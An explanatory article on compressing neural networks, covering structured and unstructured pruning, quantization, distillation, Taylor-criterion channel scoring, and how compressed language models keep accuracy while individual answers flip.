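# How structured pruning and other compression change the calibration, robustness and safety behaviour of neural networks

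## What does compressing a neural network mean, and what can it change?

Compressing a neural network means changing a trained network so that it needs less memory or computation to run. The three main methods are pruning, which removes parts of the network; quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits; and distillation, which trains a smaller network to copy it. Engineers usually judge the result by accuracy, the share of test questions the network gets right. But compression can also change the probabilities a network assigns to its answers, which inputs it gets wrong, and which requests a chat model declines, because a method designed only to preserve accuracy does nothing to preserve these other behaviours.

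### The parts of a network

LeNet-5, a 1990s image classifier that reads handwritten digits, is small enough to describe layer by layer. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera and Ameen, 2021) counts about 60,000 parameters in its five layers, or stages of calculation. Most parameters are weights, which are numbers learned in training that multiply a layer's inputs. The first layer slides six filters, each a five-by-five grid of weights, across a 32-by-32 image. At each position, a filter's 25 weights multiply the 25 pixels beneath them, and the sum of the products becomes one value in a new 28-by-28 grid, called a channel. The values are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs, such as a stroke at a certain angle. The next filter layer turns the six channels into sixteen, and the final layers reduce these to ten numbers, one per digit.

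These ten raw scores, written z, are the logits. In current implementations the softmax function turns them into output probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network given a scrawled digit outputs a logit of 2 for "4", 1 for "9" and values far below zero for the rest. The probabilities are then about 0.73 for "4" and 0.27 for "9", so the network's answer is "4" and its confidence is about 0.73.

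Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which here is 0.31 if the digit was a 4 and 1.31 if it was a 9. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) describes training as repeatedly computing gradients on a small batch of examples and moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

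Llama 3 8B works on the same principles at more than a hundred thousand times the size. Meta released this language model in 2024, and compression researchers still use it as a test subject. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces a logit for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens that could come next. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers and represents each token between them as a list of 4,096 numbers. Every layer has two parts. The first consists of 32 attention heads, each of which compares the current token with earlier ones and brings over information from those that match. The second, the feed-forward part, processes each token separately through 14,336 intermediate values, which correspond to the channels of an image classifier. Multiplying out these dimensions gives about 218 million weights per layer, four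 fifths of them in the feed-forward part.

### Removing parts

Structured pruning removes whole units. For example, removing one of the six filters in LeNet-5's first layer removes its 25 weights, its channel, and every weight in the next layer that reads that channel. That is another 400 weights if all sixteen filters in the next layer read all six channels. Because removing a unit removes weights from both its own layer and the next, keeping half the channels throughout a network leaves roughly a quarter of its weights. *Rethinking Weight Decay For Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (2020) describes this quadratic effect.

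Deleting one feed-forward channel from one layer of Llama 3 8B removes 12,288 weights across three matrices. If only one matrix shrank, the three would no longer fit together, so Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, remove such coupled weights as a group. Deleting an entire layer is simpler but cruder. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, point out that each deleted layer removes a share of the parameters, the computation per token and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far.

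The simplest rules for choosing which units to remove are based on the size of the weights. Others, such as the Taylor criterion, use gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a unit were removed.

Structured pruning produces an ordinary network with narrower or fewer layers, which ordinary hardware can run faster. The speedup depends on which layers are pruned. A weight in the first layer of LeNet-5 is used in 784 multiplications per image, one for each position of its filter, while a weight in the last layer is used in only one. Pruning near the input of such a network therefore saves mostly time, while pruning near the output saves mostly memory.

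Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the network's shape. It is the most flexible option because a channel that is useful overall may still contain many weights that are not. However, it is harder to save space this way. A matrix with scattered zeros takes up as much room as before unless one stores only the nonzero values and their positions. If each weight and each position takes 16 bits, this saves nothing for a matrix that is half zeros. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* that the overhead is worse with 8-bit weights, because the positions take up twice as much space as the values.

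Speed is the other difficulty. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers that they read from memory in long runs. When the remaining weights are scattered, they break up these runs, and the processor has to look up each weight's position before it can fetch the matching input. Mishra and colleagues call the speedup negligible and at times negative, even with 95% of the weights removed. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, conclude that only structured pruning speeds up a network without special hardware or software. However, this depends on which machines are common. According to *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"* (2023), scattered zeros do speed up networks on CPUs and custom accelerators, and GPU support has been improving.

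Semi-structured pruning is a compromise designed around particular hardware. In the most common version, the 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. Given 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, the simplest rule zeroes the two smallest in magnitude, −0.1 and 0.3. Storing the two remaining 16-bit values, plus two bits each to mark their positions, takes 36 bits instead of 64, a saving of about 44%. Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA describe circuits in the company's GPUs that skip the zeros and up to double the speed of matrix multiplication. On a processor without such circuits, the pattern makes the file smaller but has little other benefit.

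### Fewer bits, or a smaller copy

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. In a simple 4-bit scheme, each weight becomes a whole number from −8 to 7, and a group of weights shares one scale factor. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.3. If the same group contains a weight of 7, the scale has to rise to 1 to fit it, and 0.34 is read back as 0. Some methods therefore store such outliers separately at higher precision.

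The memory saved follows almost directly from the number of bits per weight. Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, give the size of a seven-billion-parameter model as about 13 GB with 16-bit weights, 7 GB with 8-bit and 4 GB with 4-bit. The time saved depends on whether engineers also quantize the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. If they do, a suitable processor can do the arithmetic in small integers. If they quantize only the weights, the processor typically converts these back to 16 bits before multiplying, and the time saved comes from moving fewer bytes out of memory. This saving is still large when a language model writes for a single user, because each new token requires reading essentially all the weights again.

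Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a network after training. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. This takes more compute but tends to work better at very low bit widths.

Distillation leaves the original model unchanged and trains a smaller one, the student, to reproduce its outputs. The original's probabilities give the student more information than the correct answer alone. For example, probabilities of 0.73 for "4" and 0.27 for "9" show that this particular 4 resembles a 9, which the label "4" does not. The student's smaller size saves memory and computation on any hardware, but producing it requires a training run. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) describes a common pipeline for language models that combines pruning and distillation, in which developers first prune the original to obtain the student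 and then distil the original into it.

### Scoring data, recovery training and two meanings of "calibration"

Most pruning and quantization methods for language models need a sample of inputs, because how much a weight matters depends on what passes through it. This sample is the scoring data. It is small and needs no labels. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, give the customary amount as 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in all. Many methods then work layer by layer. If W is a layer's weight matrix and X holds the inputs that the scoring data produce at that layer, the method looks for compressed weights Ŵ that make

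‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. The objective covers only what is in X. If some pattern of activity arises only in, say, medical questions or requests for dangerous help, and the scoring data contain neither, nothing in the formula directly protects the layer's response to it.

Recovery training is further training after pruning to regain lost performance. Authors also call it fine-tuning or healing, and the amount varies enormously. Mishra and colleagues repeat the whole original training with the pruned weights held at zero. Salim and colleagues use 32 examples from each dataset to choose what to prune, then train on 1.5 million tokens, which is very little for a language model. Both procedures change the surviving weights. An experiment that tests only the final model therefore cannot separate the effects of pruning from those of recovery training.

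Many papers call the scoring data "calibration data", but calibration also has an older meaning that matters just as much here. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), as in statistics generally, calibration (or confidence calibration) is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A method can use plenty of "calibration data" and still produce a badly calibrated model. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in both senses because it studies how the choice of calibration data affects the model's probabilities.

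### Keeping the score and keeping the behaviour

Compression is accuracy-preserving if the model's average test score stays within some tolerance of the original's. It is behaviour-preserving if, for a typical input x, the distance between the output distributions p_original(· | x) and p_compressed(· | x) is small. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) observe in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that people who compress language models have mostly checked accuracy and assumed that behaviour was preserved too.

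A compressed model can match the original's accuracy and still give different outputs. Accuracy is an average, so changes can cancel out. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) notes that changes to 3% of a model's answers (called flips) can leave its accuracy the same if as many answers become right as become wrong. Accuracy also depends only on the top answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model whose probabilities for two options move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.95 and 0.05. The answer and the score stay the same, but a system that passes doubtful cases to a person would have passed this one on with the original model and not with the compressed one.

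Fidelity to the original is not always the better aim, because a copy that corrects some of the original's mistakes counts as less faithful. Yang and colleagues point out that adjusting a model's probabilities after quantization can bring them closer to the truth while taking them further from the original's. The case for fidelity depends on how much work has gone into examining the original. If a team has spent months finding out where a model fails and has built other software around its scores, an unfamiliar set of errors may be worse than a familiar one of the same size. Showing that the errors are the familiar ones requires comparing individual answers, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) argues that an overall accuracy figure cannot replace that comparison.

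No single number can describe a network's behaviour, so researchers measure parts of it. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the compressed model gives the same answer as the original. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Robustness to distribution shift is how well performance holds up on inputs unlike the training data, such as blurred photographs. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. Subgroup performance is accuracy measured separately for particular groups of people or rare kinds of case. Capability retention is how much of each skill, such as arithmetic or following instructions, a language model keeps. Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests a model declines, and over-refusal is when it declines harmless ones. Truthfulness is the tendency to give true answers and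 avoid repeating common falsehoods.

### The tested model and the deployed copy

These changes matter in practice because people often use a different version of a model from the one that was tested. Xu, Khan and colleagues (2025) write in *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* that developers usually train a model on powerful machines and then compress it to fit a device near the patient or the camera. A 13 GB language model must be compressed to fit on a phone with 4 GB of memory. Maliakkal and colleagues consider the 4-bit version feasible there, which seems optimistic because the operating system also needs memory. A smaller or more heavily compressed model would differ even more from the tested one. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can prune or quantize them, and the developer may never examine the result.

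*Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) treats the reference model's validated behaviour as the specification for interpreting commands, and any update to the model as a new artifact that must go through full acceptance testing. Few users outside space robotics could test every compressed version they try this thoroughly, so it helps to know in advance which properties compression is likely to change.

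## How does Taylor-criterion pruning choose what to remove?

The Taylor criterion scores each channel by estimating how much the loss would change if that channel were removed. Pruning then removes the channels with the lowest scores. The criterion estimates all the changes at once from gradients, which training computes anyway. Measuring the changes exactly would require switching off each channel in turn and rerunning the network on a sample of inputs. For ResNet-101, an image classifier with about 20,000 prunable channels, this would take about 20,000 runs, and the results would go out of date once the first channels were removed.

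### From curvature to gradients

The idea dates from around 1990, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, objected to the habit of deleting the smallest weights first. A small weight can matter a great deal if the loss is sensitive to it. They defined the saliency of a weight as the change in loss that deleting it causes, and estimated this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. If each weight u_i changes by δ_i, the loss L changes by about

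ΔL ≈ Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δ_i δ_j

Here g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i (its gradient), h_ii is the curvature, and h_ij describes how the effects of two weights interact. Even their small digit-reading network, with about 2,600 adjustable weights, has 6.5 million second derivatives h. They therefore dropped the interactions and everything beyond curvature. They also dropped the slopes, which are zero at a minimum of the loss, where a fully trained network should be. Deleting weight k means δ_k = −u_k, so its saliency is

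s_k = ½ h_kk u_k²

The predicted loss matched the actual loss until about 30% of the weights had been deleted. With retraining, the network kept almost the same performance after losing about 60% of its weights.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, moved from single weights to whole channels, and from curvature back to slope. The slope averages out to about zero over the training data, but it is not zero on each example. Removing a channel may raise the loss on one image and lower it on the next. They therefore multiply the channel's values z by their gradients, average over the M positions in the image, and take the absolute value before averaging over examples:

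score = | (1/M) Σ_m (∂L/∂z_m) z_m |

The Taylor criterion was 30 times faster to compute than the saliencies of *Optimal Brain Damage* in its developers' implementation, although they note that a better implementation would close most of the gap. Its weakness was that scores from different layers were on different scales. On a network adapted to recognise bird species, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured importance of the channels was only 0.14 across the whole network. (Rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.) Rescaling the scores within each layer raised the correlation to 0.73.

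### The 2019 score

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, produced a score that needs no such rescaling. They start by defining the importance of a weight w_m as the squared change in loss on removing it:

I_m = (L(W) − L(W with w_m = 0))²

Squaring makes a fall in the loss count as much as a rise, even though a removal that lowers the loss looks like an improvement. The 2016 experiments had compared the two policies using exact measurements, and removing the channels with the smallest absolute effect on the loss preserved accuracy better than removing those whose removal lowered it most. Several large changes that were harmless individually made the network unstable when combined.

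The next step replaces the exact change with an estimate. Setting w_m to zero moves it by −w_m and leaves every other weight where it was, so

L(W with w_m = 0) ≈ L(W) − g_m w_m + ½ h_mm w_m²

Subtracting this from L(W) and squaring gives the second-order score:

I_m⁽²⁾ = (g_m w_m − ½ h_mm w_m²)²

(The published formula also includes interactions with other weights, but the experiments use this simpler form.) Dropping the curvature leaves the first-order score, which is the one in common use:

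I_m⁽¹⁾ = (g_m w_m)²

For example, if a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2 and a curvature of 0.4, the first-order estimate is that removing it raises the loss by 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 0.01. The curvature adds ½ × 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.05, so the second-order estimate is a rise of 0.15 and a score of 0.0225. On small networks, the two versions ranked channels almost equally well. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Molchanov and colleagues used only the first-order score because the second derivatives did not fit in memory.

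### From weights to channels

A channel depends on many weights, so its score must combine their products of gradient and weight. It can add the products and then square the sum, (Σ g_s w_s)², or square each product and then add, Σ (g_s w_s)². If a channel has two weights with products of 0.3 and −0.3, adding first gives 0 and squaring first gives 0.18. Adding first is the natural estimate for removing all the weights together, because their first-order effects on the loss add up. However, it agreed poorly with measured importance when the group of weights was large. Molchanov and colleagues attribute this to average gradients being close to zero after training, and they square first when they score weights directly.

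Their best results came from a gate, a number that multiplies the output of a channel. The gate always equals 1, so it does not change the network's output, but the loss still has a gradient with respect to it. Multiplying a filter's output by z has the same effect as multiplying its weights and bias by z, so this gradient equals Σ g_s w_s, the sum of each parameter times its own gradient. The gate's gradient therefore gives one number per channel without a separate sum over all the channel's weights.

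Where the gate goes matters a great deal. Many image classifiers follow a filter layer with batch normalization. This step subtracts a channel's average over the current minibatch (the small batch of examples used for one training update), divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. If the gate comes before this step, the division cancels it out: halving every value in the channel also halves the standard deviation. The gradient is then close to zero however important the channel is. If the gate comes after, the score becomes

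(γ ∂L/∂γ + β ∂L/∂β)²

which involves only two parameters and so avoids the trouble with large groups. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, moving the gate from after batch normalization to before it cut the rank correlation with measured importance from 0.955 to 0.275 for the first filter layer in each block. The second filter layer has no batch normalization directly after it in the block, and its correlation stayed at 0.811.

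### Pruning and retraining in turns

Pruning and retraining run together. For each minibatch, the program computes gradients, updates the weights as in ordinary training, and records the scores. After a set number of minibatches, it averages the scores, removes the lowest-scoring channels anywhere in the network, and repeats the process. On ImageNet, Molchanov and colleagues removed 100 channels after every 30 minibatches of 256 images. Each round used 7,680 images, fewer than eight per category on average, although a running average carried over some information from earlier rounds. Once the network reached the target size, they continued with recovery training, for 25 passes through the data in all.

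Pruning in repeated rounds helps because a channel's importance depends on which others are still there. Removing 10,000 channels from ResNet-101 over 100 rounds gave an error of 24.62% after recovery training, compared with 25.3% for removing the same number in a single step. In a test on ResNet-18 without retraining, even exact measurements of importance worked much worse when computed only once at the start.

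### How well the estimates match

To test the score, Molchanov and colleagues switched off channels one at a time, recorded the actual changes in loss on a few thousand ImageNet images, and compared the rankings. These are the rank correlations across all layers of three image classifiers:

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 score, gate after batch normalization | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
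| 2016 score | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

Part of the 2019 score's advantage comes from comparing channels in different layers, which matters because pruning selects channels from a single list for the whole network. Within individual layers of ResNet-101, the score's average correlation is 0.870, which is lower than across the whole network, while weight magnitude's is 0.651.

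In the headline result, pruning cut the computation of ResNet-101 from 7.80 to 4.70 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations per image), while its top-1 error, the share of images for which its first answer is wrong, rose only from 22.63% to 22.65%. This is a net loss of ten correct answers on the 50,000 validation images, though the number of individual answers that changed could be larger. The comparison slightly favours the pruned network, because it had extra training and its error is the lowest from any point during that training. Although the pruned network used 40% fewer operations, it took only about 17% less time on an NVIDIA V100 GPU.

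### Attention heads and language models

The gate works for any unit whose output one can multiply by a number. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put one on each attention head and scored the head by the average size of the gate's gradient:

I_h = average over inputs x of | ∂L(x)/∂ξ_h |

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" found it crucial to take the absolute value of each attention head's estimated effect on the loss separately for each input, because positive and negative effects otherwise cancel. Without retraining, about 20% of the heads could be removed from a translation model, and 40% from the language model BERT, before performance fell noticeably, and beyond that it fell sharply.

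Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, applied gradient scores to models of about seven billion parameters, giving each group of coupled weights a single score. When they ignored the coupling and pruned each matrix separately, the model lost nearly all ability to predict text. They computed the scores on only ten 128-token passages from a collection of books, about 1,300 tokens compared with the customary 262,000. They argue that the first-order term is especially useful here because the passages do not come from the model's training data, so the average gradient on them need not be near zero.

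Taylor-criterion pruning of 20% of LLaMA-7B, with no recovery training, lowered its average score on seven multiple-choice tests from 63.3% to 56.7%. Removing units at random lowered the score to 52.7%, and removing those with the smallest weights lowered it to 42.7%. Recovery training on about 50,000 examples raised the Taylor-pruned model's score to 59.2%. With half the parameters removed, a pruned and retrained model scored 48.9%.

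These experiments also revisited whether to add or square first, using absolute values in place of squares. On LLaMA-7B, scoring each parameter separately and then adding worked better than adding the signed products first, by 56.7% to 53.3%. On ChatGLM-6B, a bilingual model, the order reversed. With 10% removed, adding first gave 46.2%, while scoring parameters separately gave 36.5%, below even weight magnitude at 42.4%. The reversal, which Ma and colleagues do not clearly explain, suggests that a version of the score chosen on one language model may fail on another.

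Computing gradients for every weight takes far more memory than running the model. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same squared score but estimates the gradients indirectly. It uses LoRA, a training method that freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices. The gradients of B and A are then used to approximate the gradient of each entry in W. On LLaMA-7B, this cut the memory needed from 11.6 to 5.5 GB. The average test score after pruning and recovery was 56.6%, compared with 56.3% using full gradients and 52.8% using weight magnitude. The rankings of less important units also shifted with the order of the data, which is a problem because pruning has to choose between those units.

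### A channel that matters on one input in a hundred

All these scores combine a channel's effects on many inputs into one number, and how they combine them can determine which channel is removed. In a constructed example, gradient times weight has size 0.3 on every input for channel A. For channel B, it has size 5 on 1% of inputs and is zero on the rest. The sign in both cases means that removing the channel would raise the loss.

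| How the products are combined | Channel A | Channel B | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over inputs, then square | 0.09 | 0.0025 | B |
| Square on each input, then average | 0.09 | 0.25 | A |
| Take the size on each input, then average | 0.3 | 0.05 | B |

Removing B is the right choice for keeping the average loss low, since it adds an estimated 0.05 per input, against 0.3 for A. Removing A would raise the loss by 0.3 on every input, which multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 0.74. If that probability was 0.9 everywhere, it would fall to 0.67, and the network would still give the correct answers, with less confidence. But removing B raises the loss by 5 on the rare inputs, which multiplies the probability by 0.007, so 0.9 becomes 0.006. The network then gets essentially all the rare inputs wrong, while its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

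The 2019 method lies between the first two rows of the table because it averages the gradient within each minibatch, squares the result, and then averages over minibatches. With randomly drawn minibatches of 256, B scores about 0.0035 and is removed. B would outscore A only with minibatches of one or two inputs. The 2016 score and Michel and colleagues' score for heads use absolute values, which stop positive and negative effects from cancelling. Both would still remove B, because absolute values give no extra weight to a large effect on few inputs.

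Molchanov and colleagues tested a version that uses the gradient for each image separately. It matched measured importance slightly less well on ResNet-101 (0.944 against 0.965) and slightly better on DenseNet-201 (0.944 against 0.932). However, they measured true importance as the change in average loss, so this comparison could not show any benefit to rare inputs.

The example assumes that the average gradient is not zero. At an exact minimum of the loss on the scoring data, the products would average zero for every channel, so A could not have the same effect on every input. If the products kept their sizes but were positive and negative equally often, averaging over all inputs would give both channels a score of zero. The minibatch method would give 0.00035 for A and 0.00098 for B, so B would be kept, because when the averages are zero the score measures how much the products vary. Rare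 inputs are therefore most at risk when the average gradient is far from zero, as in unfinished training or when the scoring data is unlike the training data. Ma and colleagues rely on the second situation for language models.

If the scoring data contains none of the rare inputs, B scores zero under every rule. When 1% of passages are of the relevant kind, a random sample of ten has about a 90% chance of containing none, and a sample of 128 has about a 28% chance.

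One remedy is to score channels separately for each kind of input. Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, give the example of a neuron that detects whiskers, which may be vital for recognising cats but unimportant on average. They compute a Taylor score for each class of image. Using each neuron's highest class score overstated the importance of neurons that mattered to only one class, and lowered overall accuracy. Averaging eleven evenly spaced points in the distribution of class scores, from the lowest to the highest, worked better. But they used the scores to choose which neurons to train further, so the evidence for pruning is indirect. The method also requires knowing the relevant classes in advance.

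Even with separate scores, a pruned network has one fixed shape for all inputs. *InterPruner* (Ming, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in object detectors that combine ordinary and infrared images, where the useful channels depend on the lighting. It weights the channels according to a description of each scene, but then has to average the weights over the scoring data to decide which channels to delete, so it can still delete a channel needed only in an unusual scene.

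### Joint effects, large steps and retraining

Taylor-criterion pruning also scores units one at a time. If two channels detect the same pattern and the network needs only one, both may score low, and removing both does damage that neither score reflects. Such neglected interactions matter more as deletions accumulate, which is one reason the predictions of *Optimal Brain Damage* failed once more than 30% of weights were deleted. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) argued that the method often removes the wrong weights, and proposed using all the second derivatives instead. Attention heads have the same problem. Of the 96 heads in the encoder of their translation model, Michel and colleagues found only eight whose removal alone made a statistically significant difference, and four of those removals improved the translations. Yet the model could not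 do without most of its heads at once. Recomputing the scores after each round reduces the problem, since the second of two duplicates should score higher once the first is gone, but it does not help if both are removed in the same round.

Another limit is that the expansion takes the slope of the loss at the channel's present strength and extends it in a straight line to zero strength. This works badly where the loss is flat at first and then steep, which is common for inputs that the network classifies with near certainty. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the logit of the correct answer is its probability minus one. At a probability of 0.999 the gradient is −0.001, so every channel gets a score close to zero on that input, even if removing it would change the answer. The scores therefore depend mainly on inputs where the network is unsure or wrong.

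A more basic objection is that the Taylor score estimates the loss immediately after pruning, while users get the network after recovery training. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng and Tao (2024) found almost no correlation between performance before and after retraining, even for ResNet-56, a modest image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. If so, even a perfect estimate of the immediate loss would be a poor guide to the final result. Recovery training also changed the ranking of methods in Ma and colleagues' tests on the larger LLaMA-13B. With 20% of the model removed and no retraining, the Taylor score gave 61.8%, random removal 57.1% and weight magnitude 51.1%. After recovery training, the figures were 64.0%, 59.8% and 62.1%, so the Taylor score's lead over weight magnitude shrank from 10.7 points to 1.9, and weight magnitude overtook random removal.

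The choice of score can still matter a lot. In the harsher of two tests on ResNet-20, an even smaller classifier, Molchanov and colleagues measured accuracy after retraining at 89.8% for pruning by Taylor score, 71.5% for random removal and 62.0% for pruning by weight magnitude. A gradient score can rule out disastrous removals even if it doesn't reliably find the best ones, so the objection seems strongest against fine distinctions between reasonable choices.

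Ming and colleagues try to include retraining in the score by adding to the immediate change in loss an estimate of how much of it retraining would recover. If the loss has slope g and curvature h with respect to a single remaining weight just after pruning, training that weight to its new minimum would lower the loss by about g²/(2h). Their full formula extends this to all the weights and adds a third-order correction. It requires the second derivatives that the first-order score avoids, and it still assumes that retraining moves the weights only a short distance.

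Every version of the score depends on what the loss measures. Accuracy can improve even as the loss rises. When Le Cun and colleagues used their saliencies to remove a whole layer from a digit-recognition network, the loss on test digits rose by 50% but the share of misread digits fell. The usual classification loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. If a network gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three options and the first is correct, swapping the other two leaves the loss unchanged, though it changes which mistake is more likely. The loss on clear photographs also contains no direct information about blurred or deliberately altered ones. Similarly, the loss on passages from books measures how well a language model predicts the next word of a book, so a unit's score does not count any help it gives the model in declining dangerous requests.

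## How can accuracy stay the same while the answers change?

Accuracy measures how many questions a model answers correctly, not which ones, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 test questions correctly. After compression it gets 55 of those 750 wrong and 50 of the other 250 right, so it scores 745. Accuracy has fallen by half a percentage point, but at least 105 answers have changed. The true number is probably higher, because the model may have swapped one wrong answer for another on some of the 200 questions it got wrong both times.

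Very different amounts of change could produce the same two scores. If the compressed model had lost five right answers and gained none, only five results would have changed. If it had lost 255 and gained all 250 that the original missed, 505 would have changed, and it would still have scored 745.

### Flips in language models

Dutta and colleagues gave these changes the name "flips". They applied six quantization schemes to five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and compared each copy's answers with the original's. They counted only answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are some of their results on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions with four options each, where the original Llama 2 models scored 47.2% (7B) and 63.2% (70B):

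| Quantization scheme | 7B: accuracy change (points) | 7B: flips | 70B: accuracy change (points) | 70B: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65% | −0.78 | 5.65% |

Larger models generally had fewer flips, and so did easier tests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require a written solution, an 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.522%. This matched the original to three decimal places, yet 12.4% of the results had flipped. Of the 1,319 problems in the test, 82 went from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right.

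Pruning had a similar effect, though Dutta and colleagues tested it on fewer models and tasks. As they deleted more of the final layers of Llama 2 13B, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly, even while accuracy held steady. SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, caused a significant number of flips even when it removed very little.

A study of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, had already measured agreement with the original. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, defined label loyalty as the share of inputs on which the compressed model gives the same label as the original. They also defined probability loyalty, which compares the two models' probabilities and is 100% if they are identical. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The results for removing 45% of the attention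 heads show how much depends on the kind of recovery training:

| Version of BERT | Accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 45% of heads removed | 80.9% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| The same, then ordinary training | 83.2% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| The same, then distillation from the original | 84.2% | 93.3% | 93.0% |

Ordinary training recovered almost two thirds of the lost accuracy but only about a tenth of the lost agreement, so the pruned model mostly learned to be right on different inputs from the original. Distillation recovered more of both, as expected, because it trains on the original's outputs. But the distilled model still gave a different label from the original on 6.7% of inputs, even though its accuracy was only 0.3 points lower.

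### Why gains nearly match losses

If compression changed a good model's answers at random, we would expect the model to lose many more correct answers than it gained. It starts with more correct answers than wrong ones, and a changed wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of becoming correct.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's two leading options. Compression shifts all the probabilities a little, and the answer changes if the shift closes the gap. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. The smaller margin made its wrong answers easier to change, and the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

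Their published rates imply roughly the following changes for every 10,000 questions:

| Original's answer | Compressed copy's answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 322 |
| Wrong | Right | 244 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 243 |

About 800 answers change, but the number of correct answers falls by only 78. Half of the wrong answers that change become right, compared with the third expected if the model chose at random among the other three options. This is because when a model narrowly prefers a wrong option, its second choice is often the correct one. Easier tests produce fewer changed answers because models tend to prefer one option by a wide margin on easy questions.

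### Two measures of how far the probabilities have moved

A flip records only that the leading option has changed. KL divergence and total variation compare the full sets of probabilities. If P_i is the original model's probability for option i and Q_i is the compressed model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i |P_i − Q_i|

KL divergence depends on the ratios between the old and new probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed and has no upper limit, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Total variation is the amount of probability that one would have to move between options to turn P into Q, so it runs from 0 to 1. Here are both measures for two questions with two options each:

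| | Close call | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Compressed model | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.85, 0.15 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence | 0.020 | 0.051 |
| Answer | Flips | Stays the same |

For the close call, the KL divergence is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55), or 0.110 − 0.090 = 0.020. For the confident answer it is 0.106 − 0.055 = 0.051, about two and a half times as large, mainly because the option at 0.05 has tripled in probability. Only the close call flips, because its margin was 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the confident answer.

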